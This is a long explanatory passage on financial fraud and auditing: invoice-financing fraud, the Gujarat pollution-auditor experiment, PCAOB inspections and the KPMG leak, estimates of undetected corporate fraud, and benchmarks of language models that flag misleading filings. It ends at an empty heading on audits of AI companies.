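The law firm Hogan Lovells recommends that lenders investigate borrowers more closely, tighten their contracts, reconsider who holds the loan documents and take more control of the cash. If the garages in the example had to pay the first factor directly, the other two factors would go unpaid after 90 days, unless the parts maker found another way to pay them.

Direct payment has drawbacks. Someone has to run the accounts and match each payment to an invoice, and the borrower cannot use the money in the meantime. A company may also not want customers to know that it is selling their invoices, in case they think it is short of cash.

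Shortly before First Brands went bankrupt, many factors told its customers to send payments to the factors' accounts instead. The customers could not tell which invoices the factors had bought, and many stopped paying First Brands altogether because they feared having to pay twice.

Lenders also have to check that the control exists. Two investors in Leucadia, a Jefferies subsidiary that bought First Brands' invoices, claim that Leucadia promised control over customers' payments in its documents, but that First Brands was collecting the money. Jefferies denies fraud.

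### A shared registry

A registry would let lenders compare their collateral, which none can do alone. Each lender would enter the invoices or car loans it had financed, and the registry would flag any item that another lender had already entered. In Tricolor's case, the trustee counted $548 million of double-pledged loans and $135 million of invented ones. Perfect matching would have caught the double-pledged loans, about 80% of the combined value, but not the invented ones unless Tricolor had pledged those twice as well. To catch the invented loans, the registry would also have to check vehicle numbers against official title records.

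Lenders have good reasons to be wary of sharing this information. A list of invoices reveals a borrower's customers and prices, and shows rival lenders which borrowers to approach. The registry could store a code computed from each invoice instead of the invoice itself, but a rival who guessed the details could compute the same code and confirm the guess. A borrower could also change the amount by one cent to avoid a match. Prosecutors say First Brands altered invoice amounts, so a useful registry would have to check for near matches, which requires more of the data.

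It would also produce false alarms, because when Tricolor properly moved a loan from a bank's credit line to a bond trust, both might list the loan until the bank updated its records.

The cost might be easier to justify. If one dollar in every thousand lent goes to a borrower who double-pledges, and lenders lose half of that money, a registry that prevented all of those losses would be worth up to 5 cents per $100 lent. But honest borrowers would probably bear part of the fee, and lenders who had never suffered such a fraud might refuse to join.

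Low membership would weaken the registry quickly, because it can flag a double pledge only if both lenders belong. If 70% of lenders joined and a borrower chose two at random, the registry would cover both only 49% of the time. A dishonest borrower would avoid detection more often by choosing lenders that had not joined.

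## Who pays the auditor and who inspects the auditor

A company chooses and pays its own auditor, and can hire a different firm the next year. An auditor that earns as much from a client as Andersen did from Enron therefore has a reason not to upset that client.

Auditors with a conflict of interest may still report honestly, because they have reputations to protect and investors can sue them. To measure how payment affects their reports, a researcher has to compare auditors who work under different incentives and know whether the reports are accurate. Researchers did both in the Indian state of Gujarat, where private auditors measure pollution from factories.

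### An experiment with pollution auditors

Since 1996 a court order has required highly polluting plants in Gujarat to hire an auditor, who visits three times a year to measure pollution and sends the readings to the state regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report that the regulator, the auditors and the plants all considered these reports unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

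The researchers and the regulator divided 473 plants at random into two groups. In the control group, 240 plants went on hiring and paying their own auditors. For the other 233, the rules changed in four ways over 2009 and 2010:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
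4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year the colleges also took readings at a sample of control plants, without warning those plants' auditors. The results for airborne particles, which have a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic meter, were striking:

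| Share of readings | Auditors' reports | Colleges' measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Control plants, just under the limit (75% to 100% of it) | 73% | 19% |
| Control plants, over the limit | 7% | 59% |
| Plants under the new rules, just under the limit | 39% | 14% |

The colleges did not find the pile-up of readings just under the limit that the control auditors reported. They would have found it if it had an innocent cause, such as plants cleaning up only as much as the law required or officials setting the limit at a level most plants already met. The control auditors also reported too few very low readings, presumably because inventing a figure just inside the limit cost less than measuring a clean chimney.

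Across all air and water pollutants, control auditors reported compliance 29 percentage points more often than the colleges' measurements showed it. The new rules cut that gap by 23 points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked in both groups at the same time reported more violations at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules were also polluting less than control plants, by 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports this difference as 28%. A few control plants with extremely high readings account for part of the difference, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations.

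The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the reductions, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This is probably because of how the regulator enforced the limits. It threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Accurate reports gave a plant little reason to clean up unless the regulator was likely to act on them.

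The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant under the new rules got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. If nobody rechecks the readings, an auditor can keep the higher fee and still invent them. Auditors who depend on plants for future work gain from a reputation for leniency, even if somebody occasionally rechecks their readings.

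According to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the research, Gujarat's regulator cited the study when it approved changes to its audit system in 2012. Since March 2015, software has randomly assigned auditors to plants across the state. The plants still pay for the audits, but at a fixed price. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* describes the new rules, which also include double-checking, as only part of what the experiment tested, so the 80% improvement may not apply in full to the statewide system.

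India's national Environment Audit Rules took effect on 29 August 2025, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* reports that the rules allow for random assignment of auditors but argues that the government still needs to add pooled payment and strong penalties for false reports.

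### Which accounts can someone measure again?

Financial auditors have the same motive to please a client, and results from the audit firms that worked in both groups suggest that this motive can matter a great deal. Other parts of the experiment are harder to copy. Factory auditors visit for a few days a year, but the auditor of a large company may need a year or more to understand its business, so Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning financial auditors for longer periods. They also note that auditors may have more reason to protect their reputations in a market with a few large, well-known audit firms, though they doubt that this is enough.

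The colleges' visits are the hardest part to reproduce in financial auditing. Anyone with the right instrument can sample a chimney ten days after the auditor did, and the plant's paperwork has no effect on the result. But the profit on a 20-year energy contract of the kind Enron held can't be measured this way, because it depends on forecasts, and two honest accountants might differ by millions.

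But some lines in the accounts are much closer to a smoke reading. A second checker can ask the bank in January what a balance was on 31 December, and can also verify stock in a warehouse and, usually, money owed by a real customer. If a regulator had picked 20% of large cash balances at random each year and asked the banks' head offices to confirm them, it would probably have reached Wirecard's escrow accounts within a few years. This would have cost little, because the regulator would not have needed to repeat the audit.

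### Sarbanes-Oxley and the inspectors

The United States responded to Enron by supervising auditors more closely, but companies still paid them. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 limited the other services an auditor could sell to a client and moved the job of hiring the auditor from managers to an audit committee of independent directors. It required the partner in charge of an audit to hand over to a colleague after five years. Chief executives and chief financial officers had to certify their companies' reports personally. At larger companies, the auditor also had to give an opinion on internal controls.

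The Act also ended the profession's self-regulation by creating the PCAOB, which registers auditors of listed companies and can fine or ban them. Listed companies and brokers fund it through a compulsory fee, so, like the plants in Gujarat's experiment, they cannot withhold money from an inspector they dislike.

The PCAOB must inspect a firm every year if it audits more than 100 listed companies, and at least every three years if it audits fewer. Inspectors select most audits for apparent risk and some at random, and they concentrate on difficult parts such as revenue. The PCAOB says its inspections cover portions of audits and parts of a firm's quality control system. Inspectors read the auditor's working papers and question the staff, but they do not redo the audit.

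The most serious findings, in Part I.A of the inspection report, mean that the firm gave its opinion without enough suitable evidence to support it. The accounts may still have been correct, as the Center for Audit Quality, which represents audit firms, stresses in *PCAOB Inspection Reports*. An audit can also pass inspection when the accounts are false, if forged documents in the file are convincing enough.

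The public reports do not name the companies whose audits were deficient. A shareholder can learn that inspectors faulted 13% of the KPMG audits they looked at, but not whether her company's audit was one of them. Criticisms of an audit firm's quality control also stay secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year.

### Do inspections make audits better?

Researchers in Gujarat assigned auditors at random, but nobody has done the same with inspections, so economists have had to rely on natural experiments. In a 2016 study, Phillip Lamoreaux used one involving foreign companies listed in the United States. Their auditors all had to register with the PCAOB, but some governments, including China's, refused to let its inspectors in. Lamoreaux found that auditors the PCAOB could inspect were more likely than the others to warn that a client might fail and to report weak controls, and their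 clients' accounts showed fewer signs of manipulated profits. He found no such difference before inspections began, which makes it less likely that the results reflect existing differences between countries' auditors.

Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett (2020) tested whether inspecting auditors makes investors trust companies' profit reports more. Suppose two companies each report profits 10% above forecasts. If investors trust only one of the reports, that company's share price should rise more. Inspections started at different times for different auditors, so they could compare companies whose auditors were already subject to inspection with companies whose auditors were not. They found that share prices responded more strongly to surprising profits once the inspection system covered a company's auditor.

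Both studies separate the effect of inspections from the rest of Sarbanes-Oxley reasonably well, but neither has a direct measure of the truth like the one the colleges provided in Gujarat. More warnings could mean better audits or more nervous auditors, and investors could trust inspected auditors more than those auditors deserve. The studies make it likely that inspections helped, but don't show how many false accounts they prevented.

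Auditors complain that inspections reward paperwork. Under PCAOB standards, an auditor who has no record of a test cannot prove by explanation alone that it took place. A careful auditor who noticed an odd invoice, made two calls about it and wrote nothing down may therefore do worse in an inspection than one who filled in every form. In interviews for a 2019 study by Kimberly Westermann, Jeffrey Cohen and Greg Trompeter, audit partners generally accepted that inspections had improved audits, but described the time and documentation involved as a heavy burden.

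Good audit records are still useful. Investigators had EY's working papers, so they could show that it had failed to pursue signs of fraud at Wirecard. The greater danger is that audit firms start working to satisfy inspectors, as Lehman arranged its balance sheet to look better at the end of the quarter.

### KPMG gets the list

PCAOB inspectors found serious deficiencies in roughly half the KPMG audits they examined in 2014. In 2015 KPMG hired Brian Sweet from the PCAOB, and he brought confidential information about which KPMG audits the PCAOB would inspect that year. His former colleagues leaked more lists of planned inspections to KPMG in 2016 and 2017.

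In 2016 KPMG had already signed its opinions on the banks on that year's list, but auditors have 45 days after an opinion to complete their files. KPMG staff used that time to review and strengthen the working papers of the chosen audits before the inspectors arrived. The scheme ended in early 2017, when a KPMG partner heard that her audit was on the new list and reported the leak.

A leak like this can distort the measured deficiency rate while improving few audits. Suppose 400 of a firm's 1,000 audits are deficient and inspectors choose 50 at random. They should find about 20 deficient audits, or 40%. If the firm learns which audits were chosen and fixes half of those 20 in time, inspectors will report a rate of 20%. Readers of the inspection report would think the deficiency rate had halved, but it would have fallen only to 39%, because 390 audits would still be deficient.

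Prosecutors charged six people in 2018, and a jury convicted a former KPMG partner and a former PCAOB employee the following year. Courts later threw out those convictions after an appeals court ruled in another case that this kind of confidential government information was not property under the fraud laws. KPMG paid the SEC $50 million in 2019 to settle charges over the leak and over staff who had cheated on training exams, including ethics exams.

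The researchers in Gujarat made it harder for auditors to prepare for checks, because nobody told the auditors which readings the colleges would repeat. The PCAOB had to keep its lists of audits to be inspected secret, even though its employees often hope to work for the firms they inspect. Banning employees from moving to those firms would protect the lists better, but the PCAOB might then struggle to recruit people who know how a large audit works.

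### The sudden improvement of 2025

In its 2025 inspections, the PCAOB looked at parts of 780 audits by 143 firms. Jha (2026), in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*, gives the share with a Part I.A deficiency:

| Type of firm | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) in the US | 20% | 8% |
| Big Four plus BDO and Grant Thornton | 26% | 13% |
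| Other US firms, inspected every year | 52% | 18% |
| Other US firms, inspected every three years | 53% | 32% |
| Foreign members of global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other foreign firms | 76% | 58% |
| All firms | 38% | 23% |

Among the Big Four, Deloitte and EY had the lowest rate, at 5%, followed by PwC at 9% and KPMG at 13%, according to Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*. EY's rate had been 37% two years earlier.

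*Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that audits improved so much in a year. If the earlier trend had continued, the Big Four's rate would have been between 14% and 17%. The article puts the odds at about 1 in 14,000 that chance alone produced the drop.

The article suggests that the PCAOB's board may have removed findings its staff had proposed. A firm sees a draft of its report and has 30 days to challenge it before the board. It can then ask the SEC for a review. Both steps are secret. In 2025 all four reports carried the same date. In 2026, those for Deloitte and KPMG were dated 21 May, PwC's 12 June and EY's 22 July, which might mean that some firms were disputing their findings. The article says this is speculation.

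The wider figures only partly support this suspicion. The rate at the smaller US firms inspected every year fell by 34 points, but if the board had mainly been protecting the most powerful firms, the Big Four should have improved more than everyone else. Foreign members of the global networks did slightly worse, so a general softening toward American firms would fit better, as would real improvement in the United States.

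The odds of 1 in 14,000 rule out luck only if inspectors chose audits the same way in both years, because a shift toward less risky audits would also lower the rate. The drop also came after a rise in the Big Four's rate, from 12% in 2020, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*, to 26% by 2022. Audit firms have argued in private that part of this rise came from inspectors reporting minor errors they would once have let pass, according to a news article reposted by CAalley, an Indian site for accountants. If the firms are right, more lenient inspections could have lowered the rate again with little change in the audits.

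For a rough comparison with other countries, Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports on a survey of audit regulators covering 52 jurisdictions. The share of inspected listed-company audits with at least one finding has risen since 2022. In the US, inspectors still faulted 66% of the brokerage audits they chose in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

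The PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, told Jha's publication that the board is trying to find out what produced the results. An independent reviewer could answer much of that question by comparing the draft reports with the published ones. The firms may show their drafts to clients' audit committees, and CLS Blue Sky Blog urges those committees and Congress to ask for the drafts.

### An inspector under pressure

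The PCAOB is a private nonprofit corporation with government powers, which has made its legal position awkward from the start. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld the board's existence but struck down the rule that the SEC could remove its members only for good cause. The SEC also appoints the members and approves the budget, so the PCAOB's independence depends heavily on who runs the SEC.

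In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB in a large budget bill, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC has since replaced all but one of the board's members, cut its budget and made it reduce its staff. One large law firm told auditors in July 2026 that there had never been a better time to challenge inspection findings. Kurt Hohl, the SEC's chief accountant, had already called reform of the inspections overdue.

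In June 2026, PCAOB chair Logothetis set out plans to overhaul the board's inspections and a new quality control standard (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). In August, the PCAOB was preparing to close the office that represents investors within it (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

Not every change has weakened the PCAOB. In November it set up five specialist enforcement units (Prickett, 2026, *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct*) and proposed a permanent program for inspecting the auditors of brokers. It is too early to know whether the new units will bring more cases or simply rearrange a smaller staff.

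The PCAOB was created to address auditors' dependence on the companies they examine, but it now has a similar problem because it depends on politicians whom the audit firms can lobby. Audit firms do not fund the PCAOB, which helps, but someone still decides the size of its budget.

### Changing auditors by law

Mandatory rotation makes a company change its audit firm after a fixed number of years. An auditor who must leave has less future income to protect and knows that a competitor will soon review the same accounts. Three former SEC chairmen recommended rotation to Congress in 2002, but Sarbanes-Oxley required only a change of partner. The PCAOB considered requiring firm rotation in 2011 but dropped the idea after strong opposition from companies and in Congress. The European Union has required listed companies to change audit firms since 2016, normally after ten years, though countries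 may allow 20 if the company puts the audit out to tender.

New auditors know the least about a company. In Italy, which has had auditor rotation since 1975, Mara Cameran and colleagues (2015) found that incoming auditors worked about 17% more hours than normal in the first year, but the quality of reported earnings was still lower in the first three years after a change than later.

A fraudster can also work around the rule. The Italian dairy company Parmalat had to replace Grant Thornton as its main auditor in 1999, but kept the firm for some subsidiaries. One of these, in the Cayman Islands, supposedly held almost €4 billion at Bank of America. The money did not exist, and the bank said in December 2003 that the document confirming the account was forged.

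Gujarat's old system is perhaps the best evidence against relying on rotation alone. It barred an audit firm from working at the same plant for more than three years in a row, yet 29% of readings were still falsely reported as compliant. The plant chose each new auditor, so when rotation forced a change, it could pick another lenient one.

### Letting someone else choose

A regulator could assign auditors instead, as South Korea's does part of the time. Since 2020, many listed companies there that have chosen their own auditor for six years have had to accept the regulator's choice for the next three. Before that, the regulator assigned auditors mainly to companies with particular problems. Jeong-Bon Kim and Cheong Yi (2009) found that those companies made fewer of the judgment-based adjustments that managers can use to inflate profits. However, the regulator had picked the companies because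 they were unusual, so the comparison is much weaker than Gujarat's random draw.

Whoever assigns an auditor must also set the fee, and the system can fail if the fee is too low. In England, a central body appoints auditors for nearly all councils. Fees fell sharply in the 2010s while the work became harder. Few firms wanted the contracts, and auditors finished only about 1% of the audits for 2022–23 by the deadline. Staff shortages and new accounting rules also contributed to the backlog. The researchers in Gujarat avoided the problem of low fees by paying 45,000 rupees for work that had been selling for 24,000.

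Random assignment is also harder for large companies. Only a handful of firms can audit a global bank, and some of them will already be advising it, so the draw might include just one or two names. A regulator that chose auditors case by case would avoid bad matches, but companies and audit firms would then have a reason to lobby it.

### Making an insurer pay

Joshua Ronen, an accounting professor, proposed in 2002 that companies buy insurance to compensate investors for losses caused by misstatements in company accounts. The insurer would choose and pay the auditor. Suppose a policy covers $500 million of losses and the insurer puts the yearly chance of a full claim at 0.4%, for an expected cost of $2 million a year. If extra tests costing $300,000 would halve that chance, the insurer would pay for them because they save it $1 million in expected claims, whereas a finance director who hires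 the auditor sees only a bill that is $300,000 higher.

Companies would also publish the amount of cover and the premium. Investors could then compare two wholesalers by the premiums charged by an insurer with its own money at risk, which is more informative than comparing two identical clean opinions.

Listed companies have not adopted the idea, so the only evidence for it is theoretical. Large accounting frauds are harder for insurers to price than fires, which are common and mostly unrelated. The frauds are rare, and several may come to light together when a boom ends and credit becomes scarce. The losses can also be far larger than any likely policy would cover, as Wirecard's were. An insurer wants accurate accounts at first, but once investors file a claim, it has an interest in defending the accounts, because it saves money if it can show that they were not materially wrong.

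## How much fraud is caught, and by whom

Known cases such as Enron and Wirecard cannot show whether auditors and regulators catch most frauds or only a few, because a fraud that nobody exposes leaves no public record. The collapse of Enron's auditor gave economists an unusual chance to estimate how many frauds stay hidden.

### What the fall of Andersen exposed

When Arthur Andersen collapsed, its clients had to hire new auditors, who had good reason to distrust the old accounts. Journalists and short sellers also searched these companies for frauds like Enron's. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) compares the frauds that surfaced at Andersen's former clients with those that surfaced elsewhere.

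Suppose Andersen had 1,000 clients, other auditors had another 1,000, and 100 companies in each group were committing fraud. The usual checks expose 33 of the frauds at the other auditors' clients, while the extra scrutiny exposes all 100 at Andersen's. Researchers see only the 33 and the 100. Dividing 33 by 100 gives a normal detection rate of 33%, so about two in three frauds usually stay hidden.

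This works only if Andersen's clients were no more fraudulent than other companies and the extra scrutiny exposed everything. In each row below, the usual checks really do catch 33% of frauds:

| Situation | Frauds exposed at other companies | Frauds exposed at Andersen's clients | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both assumptions hold | 33 | 100 | 33% |
| The extra scrutiny misses a fifth of the frauds | 33 | 80 | 41% |
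| Andersen's clients had 50% more frauds | 33 | 150 | 22% |

Dyck and colleagues call their estimate of hidden fraud a lower bound because the true amount is higher if the scrutiny missed some frauds or if Enron made people look harder at every company.

The last row is the more serious threat, because readers who know what Andersen approved at Enron may suspect its other clients too. But in the three years before the scandal, Andersen's large clients did not differ significantly from other companies in lawsuits over securities fraud (7.0% against 8.5%) or in later corrections to their accounts (16.4% against 13.7%). Leaving out companies in Texas, where Enron was based, hardly changes the results. From 2004 to 2006, when the special attention had faded, former Andersen clients were no longer significantly more likely to be exposed. These checks make the assumption plausible, although they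 cannot rule out a difference in undetected cases.

The comparison covered 353 former Andersen clients and 2,404 other companies, all with assets above $750 million. Misconduct counted if it began before the end of November 2001 and surfaced by the end of 2003.

| Type of misconduct | Cases | Estimated share normally detected |
|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud that an auditor helped reveal | 21 | 29% |
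| Corrected accounts, excluding clerical errors | 168 | 34% |
| Securities fraud lawsuits | 63 | 47% |
| SEC accounting enforcement | 59 | 52% |

The paper's best estimate is that 33% of fraud is caught, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. This estimate combines the first two rows, which cover the problems a new auditor was most likely to find. Under the deterrence condition for random audits, a one-in-three chance of being caught stops lying only if the penalty is at least twice the gain.

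In an average year from 1998 to 2005, about 3.4% of large companies were allegedly committing fraud that later led to a substantial lawsuit. Dividing that share by the 33% detection rate gives the study's main result, that about 10% of large companies commit securities fraud each year, with an interval of 7% to 14%.

The 10% estimate relies on a detection rate borrowed from a different kind of misconduct. Using the 47% rate estimated for the lawsuits themselves would reduce it to 7%. The paper uses the lower detection rate because some lawsuits concern matters such as secret price-fixing, which a new auditor would probably miss. An earlier draft, *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2014), estimated that only a quarter of frauds came to light and that one in seven large companies was committing fraud. The evidence that much fraud stays hidden is therefore stronger than the evidence for any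 exact figure.

### What hidden fraud costs

Dyck and colleagues estimated the cost of fraud using two figures from earlier research. A company loses about 25% of its share value when a fraud comes to light and about 11% when it stays hidden, for example because managers make bad acquisitions to cover it up. Since a third of frauds come to light, the average loss is about 16%. If 10% of companies are committing fraud, investors lose 1.6% of the value of all shares each year, or $830 billion at 2021 prices.

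This total is much less certain than the detection rate. The 11% comes from comparing the returns of companies with suspicious and unsuspicious accounts, and some of the suspicious companies were presumably honest. The calculation also seems to count the 25% loss in every year of a fraud, though a company suffers it only once. The frauds in the lawsuits lasted nearly two years on average, and counting the loss once would reduce the annual cost to about 1.2%.

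Even so, Sarbanes-Oxley could pay for itself by preventing a small amount of fraud. The authors estimate that complying with the law cost about $20 billion in 2004, and that reducing the share of companies committing fraud from 10% to 9% would save investors about $25 billion.

### Who brings frauds to light

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009), an earlier paper by the same economists, examines who exposes the frauds that come to light. They began with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits filed in the United States from 1996 to 2004. They removed small and foreign companies, dismissed cases, settlements below $3 million and several other groups, which left 216 alleged frauds. They then read about 800 news articles on each one to find out who had started its exposure.

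In 64 cases the company's own managers or directors revealed the problem, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis. The other 152 cases divide as follows:

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases | Share weighted by fines and settlements |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 17% | 17% |
| Short sellers | 14% | 14% |
| Financial analysts | 14% | 16% |
| Journalists and academics | 13% | 23% |
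| Industry regulators and other agencies | 13% | 9% |
| Auditors | 11% | 7% |
| SEC | 7% | 6% |
| Customers, competitors, shareholders and law firms | 11% | 8% |

Auditors and the SEC, whose job is to check companies' reports, together exposed only about one fraud in six. Journalists did better in the largest cases, probably because exposing a scandal at a big company builds a reporter's reputation. Banks do not appear in the table.

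It is not always clear who deserves credit for exposing a fraud. Short sellers openly exposed only five, and the study credits them with 17 more because bets against the company had risen sharply before the fraud was revealed. Those investors may have been acting on rumors that someone else had started. Journalists may also have had help from unnamed insiders, as the Financial Times depended on Wirecard's former lawyer. For Enron, the study credits Jonathan Weil's newspaper article rather than Sherron Watkins's internal warning.

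Employees have the best access to information but are often punished for revealing it. Of those who exposed fraud and gave their names, 82% said they had been fired, pushed out or moved to a lesser role. Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to come forward. Under the False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the US government can receive 15% to 30% of what it recovers. In health care, where the government pays many of the bills, employees exposed 41% of frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. In 2010 Congress created a similar program at the SEC, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money collected in larger cases.

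Auditors had little to gain by exposing a fraud. Half of the 16 who did so lost the client within about a year, while only 5% of large companies change auditors in a normal year. Some of the 16 may have resigned, so the comparison probably overstates how often companies punished them.

After the Enron and WorldCom scandals, the share of frauds exposed by auditors rose from 6% to 24%. Dyck and colleagues link this to a stricter auditing standard on fraud, approved in October 2002. But Andersen's clients were switching to new auditors at the same time, so part of the increase may have been a one-time effect of that switch.

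### Why another survey credits auditors with 2%

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, asks its members about cases they have worked on. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from around the world. Tips exposed 43% of them, internal audits 15%, reviews by managers 13% and external audits only 2%. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, so their tips exposed roughly a quarter of all the cases.

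The ACFE cases and the lawsuit study mostly cover different crimes. About 90% of the ACFE cases involved stealing or misusing an employer's assets, and only 6% involved false financial statements. The median loss in the ACFE cases was $104,000, while the median fines and settlements in the lawsuit study were $34 million. An auditor who sets materiality at $5 million is not looking for a $104,000 theft, so the 2% figure is weak evidence of how well external auditors find false accounts.

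The source of the cases also affects the findings. An investigator hired by an employer will see many frauds that the employer discovered itself, while a shareholder lawsuit usually follows news that has already hurt the share price. Neither sample includes frauds that nobody noticed. The ACFE's members also estimate that organizations lose 5% of revenue to fraud, but that is their opinion rather than a measurement. Insiders surveyed for ACFE's *The Impact of Fraud at U.S. Public Companies Benchmarking Report* (2025) put their companies' known losses at just over 1% of revenue.

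### The frauds that audits prevent

Auditors can fairly object to being judged by these counts. Suppose a finance director records $8 million of false sales, the auditor asks for the delivery notes, and the company removes the sales before it publishes its accounts. The audit has worked, but there is no lawsuit or corrected report for a researcher to count. Researchers also cannot count frauds that managers never attempted because they expected an audit. Dyck and colleagues accept that their data cannot measure either effect.

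The ACFE survey offers weak evidence that audits help. The median loss was $100,000 at organizations with an external audit and $150,000 at those without one, and frauds lasted 12 months instead of 15. Frauds lasted 8 months at organizations that used surprise audits and 16 months at those that did not. But every organization in the survey had suffered a fraud, so these figures cannot show how many frauds the audits prevented. Audited organizations also tend to be larger and to have other controls.

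Private companies in the United States often have no legal duty to be audited, so researchers can compare those that are audited with those that aren't. Michael Minnis, an accounting researcher, found in 2011 that audited private companies paid about 0.69 percentage points less interest than unaudited ones, or $69,000 a year less on a $10 million loan. Lenders evidently value audits, but part of the difference may arise because companies with nothing to hide are more willing to pay for one.

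Clive Lennox and Jeffrey Pittman (2011) found that after Britain stopped requiring audits for many private companies, those that chose to keep theirs received better credit ratings. These companies had been audited before the change too, so the improvement came from what their choice revealed about them.

The clearest evidence that audits deter cheating comes from outside corporate accounting. Benjamin Olken published an experiment in 2007 on more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money. Officials told a random group of villages that government auditors would certainly check their project, when the usual chance was 4%. Engineers then dug into the finished roads to estimate what they had cost. The threat of an audit reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points, from roughly 28% of the total. Much of the money still disappeared, which would make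 sense if the people running the projects expected auditors to miss a lot.

### Searching the accounts for warning signs

Statistical tests are a much cheaper way to look for fraud. The best known is a score that the accounting professor Messod Beneish published in 1999:

score = −4.84 + 0.92 × receivables + 0.528 × margins + 0.404 × asset quality + 0.892 × sales growth + 0.115 × depreciation − 0.172 × overheads − 0.327 × debt + 4.679 × accruals

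Each item except accruals compares this year with last year and equals 1 if nothing has changed. Accruals are the part of profit that was not received as cash, divided by total assets. A score above −2.22 is a warning sign.

A company with no changes from the previous year and no accruals scores −2.48, which is too low for a warning. If its customers took 36 days to pay last year and 54 days this year, the receivables item rises to 1.5 and the score to −2.02, which is high enough for a warning. The test is designed to find the false assets that invented sales create. It would have been less suited to Wirecard, which replaced suspicious receivables with supposed cash in its accounts.

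In 1998, students at Cornell University applied the Beneish M-score, a formula for detecting earnings manipulation, to Enron in a class project. They concluded that the company might be manipulating its profits and recommended selling the shares. The share price kept rising for about two years, so an investor who bet against Enron on their advice could have run out of money before being proved right.

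The score also flagged about 60% of large US companies in Dyck and colleagues' data for 1998 to 2000. That figure may be too high, because their paper prints the overheads item with a plus sign where Beneish had a minus. If they calculated it that way, even a company with no changes would score −2.14 and be flagged.

A later version by Beneish and colleagues identified 71% of the most important accounting scandals while flagging 18% of companies a year. How useful that is depends on how common fraud is. Out of 1,000 companies, the test flags 180:

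| Definition of fraud | Guilty companies | Correct warnings | False alarms | Chance that a flagged company is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All securities fraud, at the estimated 10% | 100 | 71 | 109 | 39% |
| Only misconduct that the SEC later acts on, at 2.6% | 26 | 18 | 162 | 10% |

The table assumes that the test catches 71% of either kind. An auditor could use such a list to decide where to look harder, because a false alarm means only some extra work. The list would be far too unreliable to justify an accusation.

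Machine learning has improved on these scores only modestly. In 2020 Yang Bao and colleagues trained a model on 28 ordinary figures from company accounts and tested it on later years. Of the 1% of companies the model ranked most suspicious, fewer than one in twenty were known frauds, and these made up only about 5% of all known frauds. Stephen Walker later argued that part of the model's advantage came from how the researchers had treated frauds lasting several years.

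Undetected fraud makes any fraud-detection model hard to judge. If two frauds in three never come to light, some of the model's apparent false alarms are correct. The model is also trained only on frauds that somebody caught, so it may be worst at detecting those committed by skilled liars.

### Asking a language model

*Do Earnings Calls Help Predict Financial Restatements?* (2026) tested whether managers' conference calls with investors contain clues that a company will later have to correct its accounts. Given one company that later made a correction and one that did not, the better of two language models would rank the right one as more suspicious about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model was released after the corrections, so its training data may have included some of them. A simpler model based on word counts scored 63%, which was not detectably better than using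 public data about the company.

*AuditFraudBench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models could identify 294 misleading passages from the filings of companies that the SEC had punished. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 flagged only 4% of them, and the best model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen, flagged 24%. But in a separate test on 34 cases, where the models also received evidence from the corrected accounts, most models recognized every false explanation.

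The contrast suggests that the models' main difficulty was a lack of outside evidence. A passage that credits rising sales to strong demand reads the same whether or not the sales are real, and a human reader would struggle too. However, every example in both tests was misleading, so a program that always answered "misleading" would have scored 100%. This means the results give no false alarm rate, and the perfect scores on the 34 cases may reflect a tendency to answer "misleading" too readily. Developers have also released stronger models since.

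*FinVerBench* (2026) is better designed in this respect. It mixes financial statements that contain errors with clean ones, counts how often a model wrongly flags the clean ones, and measures how large an error must be for the model to detect it half the time. This is a good test for mistakes that make the figures inconsistent, but not for forgeries whose figures all agree.

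## Outside audits of AI companies in 2026

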